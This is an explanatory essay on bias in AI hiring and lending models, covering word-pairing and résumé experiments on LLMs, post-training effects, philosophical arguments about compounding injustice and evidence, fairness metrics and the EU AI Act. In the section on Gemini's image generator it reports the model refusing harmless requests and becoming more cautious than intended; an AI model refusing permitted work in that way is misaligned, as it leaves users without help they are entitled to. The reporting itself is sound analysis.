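*h* + *k* − 1

where *h* is the share of the girl's words that are humanities subjects and *k* is the share of the boy's words that are sciences. Random pairing gives 0 on average, and a complete split along stereotypical lines gives 1. In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" the opposite, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

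Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four models based on Meta's LLaMA. On average, the models showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, most strongly for race. In a typical answer about race, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

A second test involved decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the executive job to candidates with white-sounding names. Bias was weaker in decisions than in word pairing, but the word-pairing results predicted bias in decisions better than embeddings did.

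These tests require a model to pair each word with a group, so, like the employer's cut-off, they can exaggerate a small preference. A model that is only slightly more inclined to pair "physics" with "boy" may do so nearly every time. The scores are therefore better evidence of the direction of an association than of its strength.

It is not clear that newer models avoid the problem. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used a version of the word test for medical subjects and reported average scores of 0.45 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. But the study by Vedula and colleagues that found persistent caste stereotypes also found that gender was the characteristic least affected when a description only implied a person's group.

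### Résumé tests that favour women or Black applicants

Résumé experiments often give the opposite impression. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as hiring managers and answer "yes" or "no" to applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white person. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white applicants or men.

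| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white applicants or men. Its racial gap was about the same size as the 2.1-point gap that an earlier experiment found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and ten of the 12 with gender results favoured women.

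Other experiments suggest that realistic details can enlarge such gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found interview rates differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates, once the instructions included realistic context.

Results for women or for Black applicants as a whole can hide differences within each group. Keita and colleagues also describe an experiment by An and co-authors (2025) in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Earlier results conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test using 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay, in which models favoured white women's names, and a study of advice, in which Black women got the least advantageous answers.

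The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the question. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history the same but changing names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases. Five fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version. When told to consider the whole profile, every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year.

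Part of that gap came from the descriptions, which used words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller experiment on 300 résumés, the researchers varied these words separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. The salary result is therefore weaker evidence about names than it first appears, though real references and CVs also often describe men and women differently.

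*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that non-white candidates had an advantage when job adverts used inclusive language and a disadvantage when the adverts used coded language about cultural fit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found effects that varied with both the model and the résumé.

Some apparent discrimination comes from the test itself. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, the results implied that minority candidates were selected 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. The difference disappeared when ties were allowed, and seven of the nine models then called at least 94% of pairs equal. The pain-management paper also describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correcting for the number of tests, and switching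 between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the names did.

The same model can show implicit gender associations and also prefer women's résumés. One test can't replace the other, because pairing words with "girl" and "boy" gives the model only associations to go on, while a résumé test gives it one person's qualifications and a yes-or-no question about that person.

### Is post-training the reason?

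Gao and colleagues suggest that the change between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models came from post-training, in which developers adjust a language model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers may have discouraged answers that disadvantage women and minorities, and some models may have overcorrected. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training, and it was the only 2023 model in the test. Developers also changed the training text and the size of their models over the same period.

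Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives better evidence. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did this for OLMo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Each version wrote stories about people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt left gender open, every stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. The stories ended up with a larger share of women than the American labour force, except in heavily male occupations.

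In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found a less consistent effect in hiring. They compared ten open models before and after post-training on choices between two applicants in 76 occupations. Post-training moved callbacks towards Black and female applicants by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average, and a few models accounted for most of that. Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point disadvantage for Black applicants to almost none. Without Gemma 3 and one other model, the average shift towards Black applicants was close to zero.

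The effect on age was larger and in the opposite direction. Post-training reduced callbacks for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, with reductions in eight of the ten models. Post-training also made the models' choices more alike. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. If many employers used such models, an older applicant would be more likely to be rejected everywhere.

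Post-training can thus change the direction of a bias, and it probably explains part of the shift towards women and Black applicants in some models. But it does not correct bias generally, and nobody has shown that it explains the whole difference between older and newer models. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested came out in April 2026, and there seem to be no published hiring tests of the leading models released since then.

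### What identical résumés leave out

Matched-résumé tests, like other tests that use identical files, do not measure systemic discrimination. Suppose a language model gave members of group B a 3-point advantage over members of A with the same record, about the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found in favour of Black applicants. If its hiring otherwise matched the invented employer's, its hiring rate for B would still be about 27 points lower than for A. It would be accurate to say that the model favoured B, but most of the effect of the schools' exclusion would remain.

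An employer therefore has to measure the direction and size of the effect in its own system, because it can't infer either from the history of the data. It needs matched résumés to test whether the model treats people with the same record differently, and it should run the test with its own job adverts, instructions and answer format. It would need roughly 1,000 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's, and many more to detect a smaller one. It also needs the selection rate for each group of its real applicants.

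## Whether it is wrong to act on accurate data from an unjust world

Suppose the invented employer makes these checks and finds that its model treats people with the same record alike, regardless of group. The employer still hires 60% of A and 30% of B, because schools kept members of B from getting certificates. Is it wrong for the employer to act on these accurate records? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a disagreement about whether people who use data only have to ensure the data are accurate and representative, or should also worry about accurate data that perpetuate unfairness.

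### The accuracy defence

The employer could defend itself with the following argument.

1. A predictor's task is to say what is likely.
2. Accurate records show what is likely.
3. The people who caused an injustice are the ones who must answer for it.
4. Therefore, someone who acts on an accurate prediction does no wrong by doing so.

*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) comes close to this view. It argues that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across demographic groups. The employer's model passes predictive parity, so it counts as non-discriminatory. But the article adds separate requirements of distributive justice for selection procedures, so its view is weaker than the full defence.

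The premise about the predictor's task is reasonable for someone who only makes forecasts, but the employer also chooses what to predict, where to put the cut-off and what to do about people below it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, point out that a high predicted risk of default does not require a lender to refuse the loan. The lender might offer different terms, for example, or direct the applicant to social services. The predictor's task gives the employer a reason not to distort its scores, but it doesn't settle whom to hire.

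Accurate records show what is likely to happen if conditions stay the same, but the decision-maker controls some of those conditions. Suppose a hospital's records show that a drug often fails in patients with unstable housing, because they miss appointments or have nowhere to store it. A prediction based on those records will be right if the hospital changes nothing, but may be wrong if it arranges transport and storage. So the hospital can't cite the prediction as a fact about these patients that leaves it no choice.

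The premise about responsibility is true of blame, since the schools are more to blame than the employer for the shortage of certificates in group B. But an injustice can give moral reasons to someone who didn't cause it. If a landlord learns that a tenant is behind on the rent because a prejudiced manager dismissed her, most people would think this has some bearing on how soon to evict her. The defence needs the stronger premise that an injustice gives moral reasons only to the people who caused it, and Hellman rejects that premise.

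### Adding to an earlier wrong

People might owe victims of injustice several things, including compensation and help in building fairer institutions. Hellman is interested in something narrower, which is how to treat victims when one has to deal with them now. Her principle is that if an act will compound a prior injustice, this counts as a reason against the act. An act compounds an injustice when two conditions hold:

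- The person acting takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for the act.
- The act makes the harm of the injustice worse or more lasting.

The idea comes from a 1969 American court case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The court held that an employer whose system carries past discrimination into the present is still discriminating, except to the extent that safety and efficiency require the system. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) turned this into a general moral duty.

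Her clearest case is about life insurance. Amy's partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year, even if she leaves him. An insurer that prices purely by risk will therefore charge her more. The insurer uses the abuse as its reason, and Amy suffers a financial loss on top of the violence, so both conditions hold.

Suppose a life insurance policy pays $100,000, and the yearly chance of death is 1 in 1,000 for most customers and 3 in 1,000 for victims of abuse. The insurer would break even by charging the two groups $100 and $300 a year. If 2% of its customers are victims of abuse, it could instead charge everyone $104. But a rival that charged non-victims $100 would attract them and leave the first insurer with the customers who are more expensive to cover. Hellman thinks insurers should not charge victims more, and that it may take a law to make this possible.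 She cites a count of 42 American states with laws against at least some insurance discrimination against victims of abuse.

Another of Hellman's cases is closer to the invented employer's. Aliyah went to a poor school because the government distributed resources unjustly, and an employer rejects her because she lacks skills, without caring why she lacks them. Hellman accepts that the employer is less responsible than the state, but holds that it still bears some responsibility, because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schooling was unequal. By the same reasoning, the invented employer compounds an injustice when it rejects someone from group B who has no certificate because good schools excluded them.

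The employer can't tell exactly which applicants these are. If 300 of the 700 non-holders in B would have a certificate in the intended world, rejecting any one of the 700 has about a 43% chance of compounding an injustice. Hellman argues that the principle still applies under this kind of uncertainty if there is good reason to believe that injustice is the cause, although the reason against acting gets weaker as that becomes less likely.

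Other considerations can also outweigh the reason. Someone whose abusive partner was himself abused may add to his suffering by leaving, but the danger of staying matters more. An employer likewise has good reasons to want skilled workers, including other people's safety. Hellman accepts that her principle may make a difference only for candidates slightly less skilled than their competitors. The gap between an 80% and a 40% chance of doing well is much wider, so her principle would probably not require the employer to hire non-holders for a job in which mistakes injure people. It would still give the employer a reason to look for something better than rejecting them, such as a paid course.

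It is less clear why the principle should cover only injustice. Hellman imagines Brett, who has committed a crime and whose father and older brother are in prison. Crime in the family predicts reoffending, so a parole board might hold it against him. Someone who objects to this may think that people should also avoid compounding bad luck. Hellman leaves open whether they should. Extending the principle to bad luck would make it apply to very many decisions, since most lenders, insurers and employers put some weight on things people could not help.

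### A wrong to a person or a harmful pattern

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate selection can be morally objectionable but doubts that it wrongs people in the way Hellman describes. Suppose a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. One prisoner scores badly because childhood abuse affected a trait that makes violence more likely. By keeping him in prison, the state adds to the harm of the abuse and acts on one of the abuse's effects. But the state cares only about the trait, which would matter just as much in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks that the state owes him what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

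Another example concerns a shop struggling after a robbery. Hellman holds that a competitor who opens nearby compounds the robbery only if the robbery, or the trouble it caused, is a reason for opening. Eidelson imagines a company that opens wherever there is unmet demand. It is responding to an effect of the robbery, but staying away to let the shop recover would be charity, not something it owed the owner.

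On this view, the insurance case disturbs people because putting a price on abuse can express acceptance of it. Eidelson supports this with the case of an employer who rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalisation about Black applicants. She has suffered little racial injustice, so the rejection doesn't worsen any earlier injustice to her, but it seems wrong for much the same reason as the insurer's pricing. An employer who simply looks for skills need not express acceptance of any injustice.

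These examples challenge the part of the principle that covers the effects of an injustice, but they don't refute it. Public safety is a strong reason to keep a dangerous prisoner in custody, so the decision might seem acceptable only because safety outweighs the reason against it. A better test would be to compare two equally dangerous prisoners competing for one place on a release programme, one dangerous because of abuse and the other because of an illness. If the abuse should count at all in choosing between them, Hellman has identified something that Eidelson leaves out. In a published reply, Hellman suggested that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

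Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political theorist, also thinks that the principle misidentifies the wrong. He holds that compounding injustice is often wrong, but because it is disrespectful or breaches a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged (summarised in Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2023, *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*). *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* similarly proposes, in an abstract from Aarhus University, that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better.

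Two applicants from group B show how these duties differ. The first has no certificate because good schools turned her away, but she has since inherited money and lives comfortably. Rejecting her for lacking a certificate compounds an injustice, but it does not add to the burdens of someone who is badly off. The second is poor because of discrimination, and the employer rejects him because of an eye condition unrelated to that discrimination. Rejecting him does not compound an injustice, but it harms someone who is already unjustly worse off. People who object more strongly to the second rejection have some reason to side with Lippert-Rasmussen.

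He also argues that algorithms would rarely breach some versions of the duty not to compound injustice. Hellman admits that the duty would seldom apply if the decision-maker had to use the fact that someone was a victim as a reason. She therefore extends it to decision-makers who use the immediate effects of injustice as a reason, an extension that Eidelson finds unconvincing.

Eidelson himself objects to accurate selection because of its effects on society. Inequality along lines of race or gender does more harm than equally large inequality scattered at random, for several reasons. Employers start to use the visible trait as a proxy for skill, and people who expect rejection put less effort into acquiring skills, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Where neighbourhoods and friendships are segregated, one person's bad luck also reduces the opportunities of others in the group. Stigma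 then makes the rest of society less sympathetic to them. Eidelson contrasts, for example, the American responses to crack cocaine in Black communities and opioids in white ones.

Hiring 60% of A and 30% of B is then a problem because it sustains such a pattern. Sustaining the pattern would be a problem even if it had arisen innocently, and even if the employer knew exactly who would do well and hired 64% of A and 52% of B. Imperfect prediction makes the problem worse, because capable members of a disadvantaged group often have records that look less like those of other successful people.

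This account covers some cases that the principle against compounding does not. For example, a minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, but the height difference between women and men did not result from a wrong. The account also explains why group membership matters, because a decision affects the pattern only if it affects members of the group. Eidelson accepts that the account therefore does not help a member of A who went to an equally bad school.

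The account works less well as a criticism of a single employer. One firm's hiring has very little effect on inequality across a society, so the harm of the pattern is a better reason to adopt a rule that binds every firm than to blame one of them. The account also gives a rejected applicant no personal complaint. Hellman's principle is more relevant to Aliyah, who wants to know whether this employer treated her badly.

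### Treating like cases alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that a lender's procedure can be unfair even if it gives the same answer to two applicants with the same chance of repaying a loan. Their argument challenges the accuracy defence, which seems to fit well with the old idea that fairness means treating like cases alike. On that idea, it is hard to see what is unfair about the lender's procedure, whatever one thinks of the results.

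Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a lender whose highly accurate model correctly gives three loan applications the same high risk score. One is from a single mother with gaps in her employment because she can't get affordable childcare. Another is from a couple in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. The third is from someone who has had no comparable disadvantage. They hold that the cases are not alike in the morally relevant sense, because structural injustice (unjust disadvantage produced by institutions and practices together) explains the risk in the first two but not in the third. Here the injustice affects both the features and the chance of default, so the features predict default well even though nothing in the model represents the cause.

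Deleting protected attributes makes the cause even harder to see. Formerly redlined neighbourhoods, for example, tend to be hotter than others because they have more pavement and fewer trees. A model could therefore pick up the effects of redlining from temperature records, and a lender that had removed race from its data would have trouble noticing.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also object to a kind of hasty belief that they call doxastic negligence. A loan officer is negligent if she forms a belief about how to treat an applicant purely from an algorithm's output, without considering whether the output should decide the matter. She can be negligent even if the belief is right. To avoid negligence, she should ask what other options there are, whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another, and whether she has biases of her own. If she is reasonably sure that injustice has disadvantaged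 one applicant, she should offer that applicant a more lenient rate. If she is unsure, she should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more.

One worry is that injustice affects so many decisions that lenders would never finish deliberating. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that efficiency matters much less than avoiding unfairness on a massive scale. They add that a lender who suspends belief could still act, for example by approving more loans to disadvantaged groups or treating refusals as open to revision.

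Their reply assumes that people's biases are more likely to match existing injustice than to oppose it. This is plausible, but if it is true, relying on people's deliberation to correct a model is risky. A loan officer deciding whose hardship counts may be more sympathetic to people like herself. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen report a related point by the philosopher Thomsen, that using a discriminatory algorithm may not be wrong if the alternative is a worse decision process.

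Calling the problem procedural also raises a difficulty, because the lender can answer that risk of default is the only similarity between applicants that matters for a loan, and that childcare is the government's responsibility. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that treating like cases alike means little without a principle about which similarities matter. To show that the cause of a risk matters to a lender, they need something like the principle against compounding injustice or the argument about unequal patterns. Their point about hasty belief does not depend on showing this, because a lender can know that an applicant will probably default and still have no good basis for believing that refusal is the best response.

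### Evidence in a world without the injustice

Loi and colleagues propose a different test, of the evidence behind a decision. They compare two ways for a city to decide where to send police. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, an algorithm searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. Many people find the cameras less unfair, even though both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods if more crime happens there, and so expose innocent residents of those neighbourhoods to more stops and searches.

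Other accounts have trouble explaining this reaction. The two systems could have the same error rates, and race influences where both of them send police. Both also add to the effects of earlier injustice, so the principle against compounding gives a reason against each. Loi and colleagues think that the difference lies in why the evidence is informative. They ask whether it would still be informative in a nearby possible world without the relevant injustice, and recommend four steps:

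1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism.
4. Check whether the evidence would still be informative there. If so, it passes.

Camera footage passes because a camera would record a crime in a just society too. Historical crime data fail if past crimes predict future ones only because segregation and lack of investment concentrated poverty in certain places. The table gives these and some of their other examples.

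| Evidence | Why it is informative | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Past crime in a segregated, poor district | Injustice has concentrated poverty there | No |
| Past crime at a busy station | Crowds attract thieves | Yes |
| Camera footage of a crime | The camera recorded the event | Yes |
| Diabetes, where it makes a drug less effective | The body responds differently | Yes |
| Unstable housing, for predicting whether treatment works | Patients miss appointments | No |

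The diabetes example passes the test even if injustice is part of why some groups have more diabetes, because the test is about the link between diabetes and the drug's effect, and that link is biological.

When evidence fails the test, the right response depends on how people use the evidence. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about punitive uses, such as extra patrols and searches. For supportive uses, failing the test is an additional reason to act on the evidence. A city could use the same crime data to decide where to improve street lighting or pay for community mediation. A hospital that knows unstable housing makes treatment fail should offer help with transport or housing rather than withhold the drug. If evidence passes, the test adds no restriction, although other moral considerations may.

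Separating punitive uses from supportive ones explains why people can object to a prediction in one setting and want it in another. But the line between them is not always clear. A police patrol may protect one resident from burglary and subject another to a pointless search. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that officers who act as helpful neighbours could count as support.

It can also be hard to know what would happen in the imagined world. Loi and colleagues think the link between earlier convictions and later crime could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination, while Eidelson thinks a link between criminal history and reoffending would surely exist even without injustice. Neither offers measurements. Some of the link would probably remain, since a person who is unusually violent or impulsive may offend repeatedly in any society. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable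 confidence is enough, and it is easy to reach for some evidence, such as camera footage. But people who apply the test carefully to criminal records can still disagree about the result.

### The certificate's uncomfortable result

One can apply the same steps to the certificates that the invented employer has used to select people. Suppose studying for the certificate teaches skills the job requires. That mechanism is not unjust in itself. The injustice affected who could get a certificate, not what a certificate shows about the person who has one. If schools had admitted both groups on the same terms, 60% of B would hold certificates, and holders would still do well twice as often as non-holders, so the certificate passes.

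It might seem to fail if the course taught nothing and schools had only admitted people who would have done well anyway. Suppose that in the fairer world, schools admit another 300 members of B at random from the 700 non-holders. Of those 300, 120 would do well, so B would then have 600 holders, of whom 360 would do well.

| Group B | Holders who do well | Non-holders who do well |
|---|---|---|
| Real world | 80% | 40% |
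| Fairer world, if the course teaches skills | 80% | 40% |
| Fairer world, if the course teaches nothing | 60% | 40% |

In the last row, the certificate loses some of its value as evidence, but not all of it. A test based only on whether evidence keeps its value gives no clear answer when half of that value remains. If the new students were as able as the existing ones, the certificate would keep more of its value.

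By contrast, an employer that ignored certificates and selected people by group, or by an address that reveals their group, would clearly fail the test. Group membership now helps predict who will do well, because 64% of A and 52% of B do. In the fairer world where the course teaches skills and 60% of each group has taken it, 64% of both groups would do well, so membership would not help.

So the test gives the employer a reason to be cautious about using addresses but not certificates, even though using certificates leads it to hire members of B at half the rate of members of A. Loi and colleagues would presumably treat the certificate like diabetes, as a real difference with an unjust history, which society should deal with at its source. The comparison is imperfect, because a hospital can't make the drug work better in a patient with diabetes, but an employer can often teach people to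 do a job, so support can help here even though certificates pass the test.

The test identifies whether a piece of evidence owes its value to injustice, which is important. But evidence that would be useful in any world can still carry the effects of an injustice from schools into jobs, which is what Hellman and Eidelson object to. The employer would be wrong to ignore the 30-point gap just because the evidence passes the test.

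### When ignoring a risk does harm

The accuracy defence is much stronger when it concerns the interests of the people the predictions are about. A lender that ignores a real risk may hurt the borrower. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes its criteria to lend to more disadvantaged applicants, many of whom then default and face foreclosure or bankruptcy. If they end up worse off than if they had never borrowed, the stricter criteria may be better even for reducing racial inequality.

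How far this justifies a refusal depends on whose losses the lender counts. Suppose a loan is worth $10,000 to a borrower who repays it, and a default costs the borrower $20,000. Borrowing then benefits people on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Someone with a 60% chance would lose $2,000 on average, even if the bank approved the loan out of concern for past injustice.

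Now suppose that the bank earns $2,000 from a loan that is repaid and loses $18,000 on a default. It needs a 90% chance of repayment to break even. If an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, a loan would on average gain the applicant $4,000 and lose the bank $2,000. Refusing applicants whose chance of repayment is between 67% and 90% therefore protects the bank, not the applicants. The bank may have good reasons to protect itself, especially if its losses would fall on other customers, but it can't justify these refusals as being for the applicants' own good. The reason against compounding injustice is also most likely to make a difference in this range.

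Ignoring a risk can also hide a need for help. Loi and colleagues give the example of a diabetes prevention programme. Injustice may have raised the risk of diabetes in some communities. If a health service removed that higher risk from its data to avoid repeating the injustice, it would offer fewer places to the people who need them most.

The employer could make the same mistake by scoring B's 700 non-holders at 57%, their average chance of doing well in the intended world. It would then hire them all, and about 420 would do badly. Some of those might lose the job and find the next one harder to get. The accurate figure of 40% gives the employer a reason to offer training first, which it would not have if it believed the 57% figure.

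## Who decides which values an application should serve

For group B's non-holders, the employer's 40% figure describes the world as it is, and its 57% figure describes the intended world. The employer can't choose between them until somebody decides what the model is for.

A system that learns from records of the past can have one of three aims: to describe the world as it is, to treat people as if past injustice had not occurred, or to help change the world. A statistical office has the first aim. A court may have the second when it compensates an injured child for lost future earnings. Awards based on actual wages would be lower for girls than for boys. Since 2020, California has barred courts from reducing such awards because of sex or race. The court avoids applying an old pay gap to the child, but it isn't trying to reform the job market.

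The second and third aims can require opposite decisions. Suppose a public fund can pay for 300 people to study for the employer's certificate, and everyone who takes the course passes.

| Aim | What the fund does | Holders in A | Holders in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the world | Reports the present figures | 60% | 30% |
| Act as if the injustice had not occurred | Gives each group 150 places | 75% | 45% |
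| Change the world | Gives B all 300 places | 60% | 60% |

In the intended world, where schools never excluded B, the two groups would need the course equally, so an equal split would make sense. But an equal split would leave the actual 30-point gap unchanged, so the fund has to favour B to close it.

A system that works well technically can still fail if it has the wrong aim. If the fund's statisticians reported that 60% of B held certificates because that share should hold them, not because it does, nobody would see a need for the courses. A careers website for pupils in B would make the opposite mistake if it ranked jobs by how many members of B now hold them. The same fact can inform one user and discourage another, as with an image search for chief executives.

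### Gemini's historical pictures

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users who asked for historical scenes received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the program apparently would not generate images of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people about three weeks after launch.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the program's failures. First, Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tuning was meant to serve users from all over the world, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Second, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused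 harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google wanted the program to create inaccurate historical images or refuse to depict any group.

The first cause was a confusion between two aims, showing a variety of people and showing the past accurately. Someone walking a dog can be of any ethnicity, so some variety is reasonable, but a picture of a German soldier in 1943 should show what such soldiers looked like. Racial persecution was central to the Nazi state, and a picture of a Black man in its uniform can hide that from a pupil who knows little about the period. Such a picture therefore serves even the values behind the tuning poorly.

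The refusals were a separate fault. Raghavan accepted that a user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog should get one, regardless of what the program does when a request doesn't specify ethnicity.

### When a model should notice groups

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats the Gemini pictures as one example of a wider problem. It also mentions that Gemini suggested the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and that Claude gave the same military fitness requirements for men and women. The paper defines difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to.

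Fairness tests for language models can be divided into three kinds. Descriptive tests ask about facts, and normative tests ask what should happen. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. In one review of 37 fairness tests, a model that ignored group differences altogether could pass 32. Only three tests both stated their aim and required a model to notice such differences.

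Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each, four descriptive and four normative. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. One descriptive question, about law, asks whether a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians, and the answer is Reform Jews. A normative question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest.

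Let *A* be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 where a difference matters, on which the model picks the right group. Let *W* be the number, out of the other 1,000, on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*)

A model that answers every question in the first half correctly but singles out a group on every question in the second half scores 1 and 0.5. Guessing scores about one-third on both.

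Of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on two popular fairness tests, with scores of at least 0.95. On the new questions they seldom scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness in the three larger models given them. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then wrongly answer that neither sex was.

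The descriptive results are fairly hard to dispute, but the normative ones depend on the values in the answer key. One set of questions is about whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither in various occupations. Where Black Americans are under-represented, as among management analysts, the key counts "neither" as wrong. Someone who opposes affirmative action would say "neither" is right. Wang and colleagues accept that people may contest these values, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

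Newer models still tend towards equal treatment, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that this is often a default and not an inability. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. On the four normative sets, this gave higher difference awareness than four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set. A model can raise that score by singling out groups more readily, so the result alone doesn't show better judgement. Telling models which kind of treatment was correct also did not always improve their final answers. But the method makes the model state which principle it is applying, so a user can disagree with that choice.

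### Measures that preserve and measures that transform

Developers also choose between aims when they choose a statistical test of fairness, though they may not notice. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, made this point in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They call a test bias-preserving if a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always pass it, and bias-transforming if such a model could fail.

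A perfect model of the invented employer's records would select 64% of group A and 52% of group B. It would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity because all its predictions would match the records, so both measures preserve the 12-point gap. A requirement to select the groups at equal rates is transforming because the model would fail it.

Wachter and her co-authors argue that European non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which involves removing existing disadvantages as well as not adding to them. A preserving measure takes those disadvantages as its starting point, so they think anyone who uses one for decisions about people in an unequal field should have to justify the choice. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but not to reject preserving measures in general, since a test for a disease that is more common in one group should find more cases in that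 group.

The transforming measures require further choices. Wachter and her co-authors favour comparing the groups' outcomes among people who are alike in legitimate respects. If the employer counts the certificate as a legitimate respect, its disparity falls from 30 points to zero, because it hires every holder and no one else. Statistics can't determine which comparison is right, and a court may have to decide.

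### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules on data for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for scoring people's creditworthiness. Developers must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete.

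The employer's records would meet the accuracy and representativeness requirements, which target measurement and representation bias. The duty to examine data for likely discrimination goes further. Recital 67 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, notes that bias can be inherent in data sets, "especially when historical data is being used", and that systems can then perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination.

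But Article 10 does not define an intended world. It relies on other EU law, under which a neutral requirement that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If A and B were ethnic groups, the employer would have to show that it needed the certificate and could not reasonably use something that excluded fewer people. The law limits the employer's choice without setting the share of B it must hire.

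These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date for systems in listed fields such as hiring as 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and the date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late, and by October only one, on quality management, had come out.

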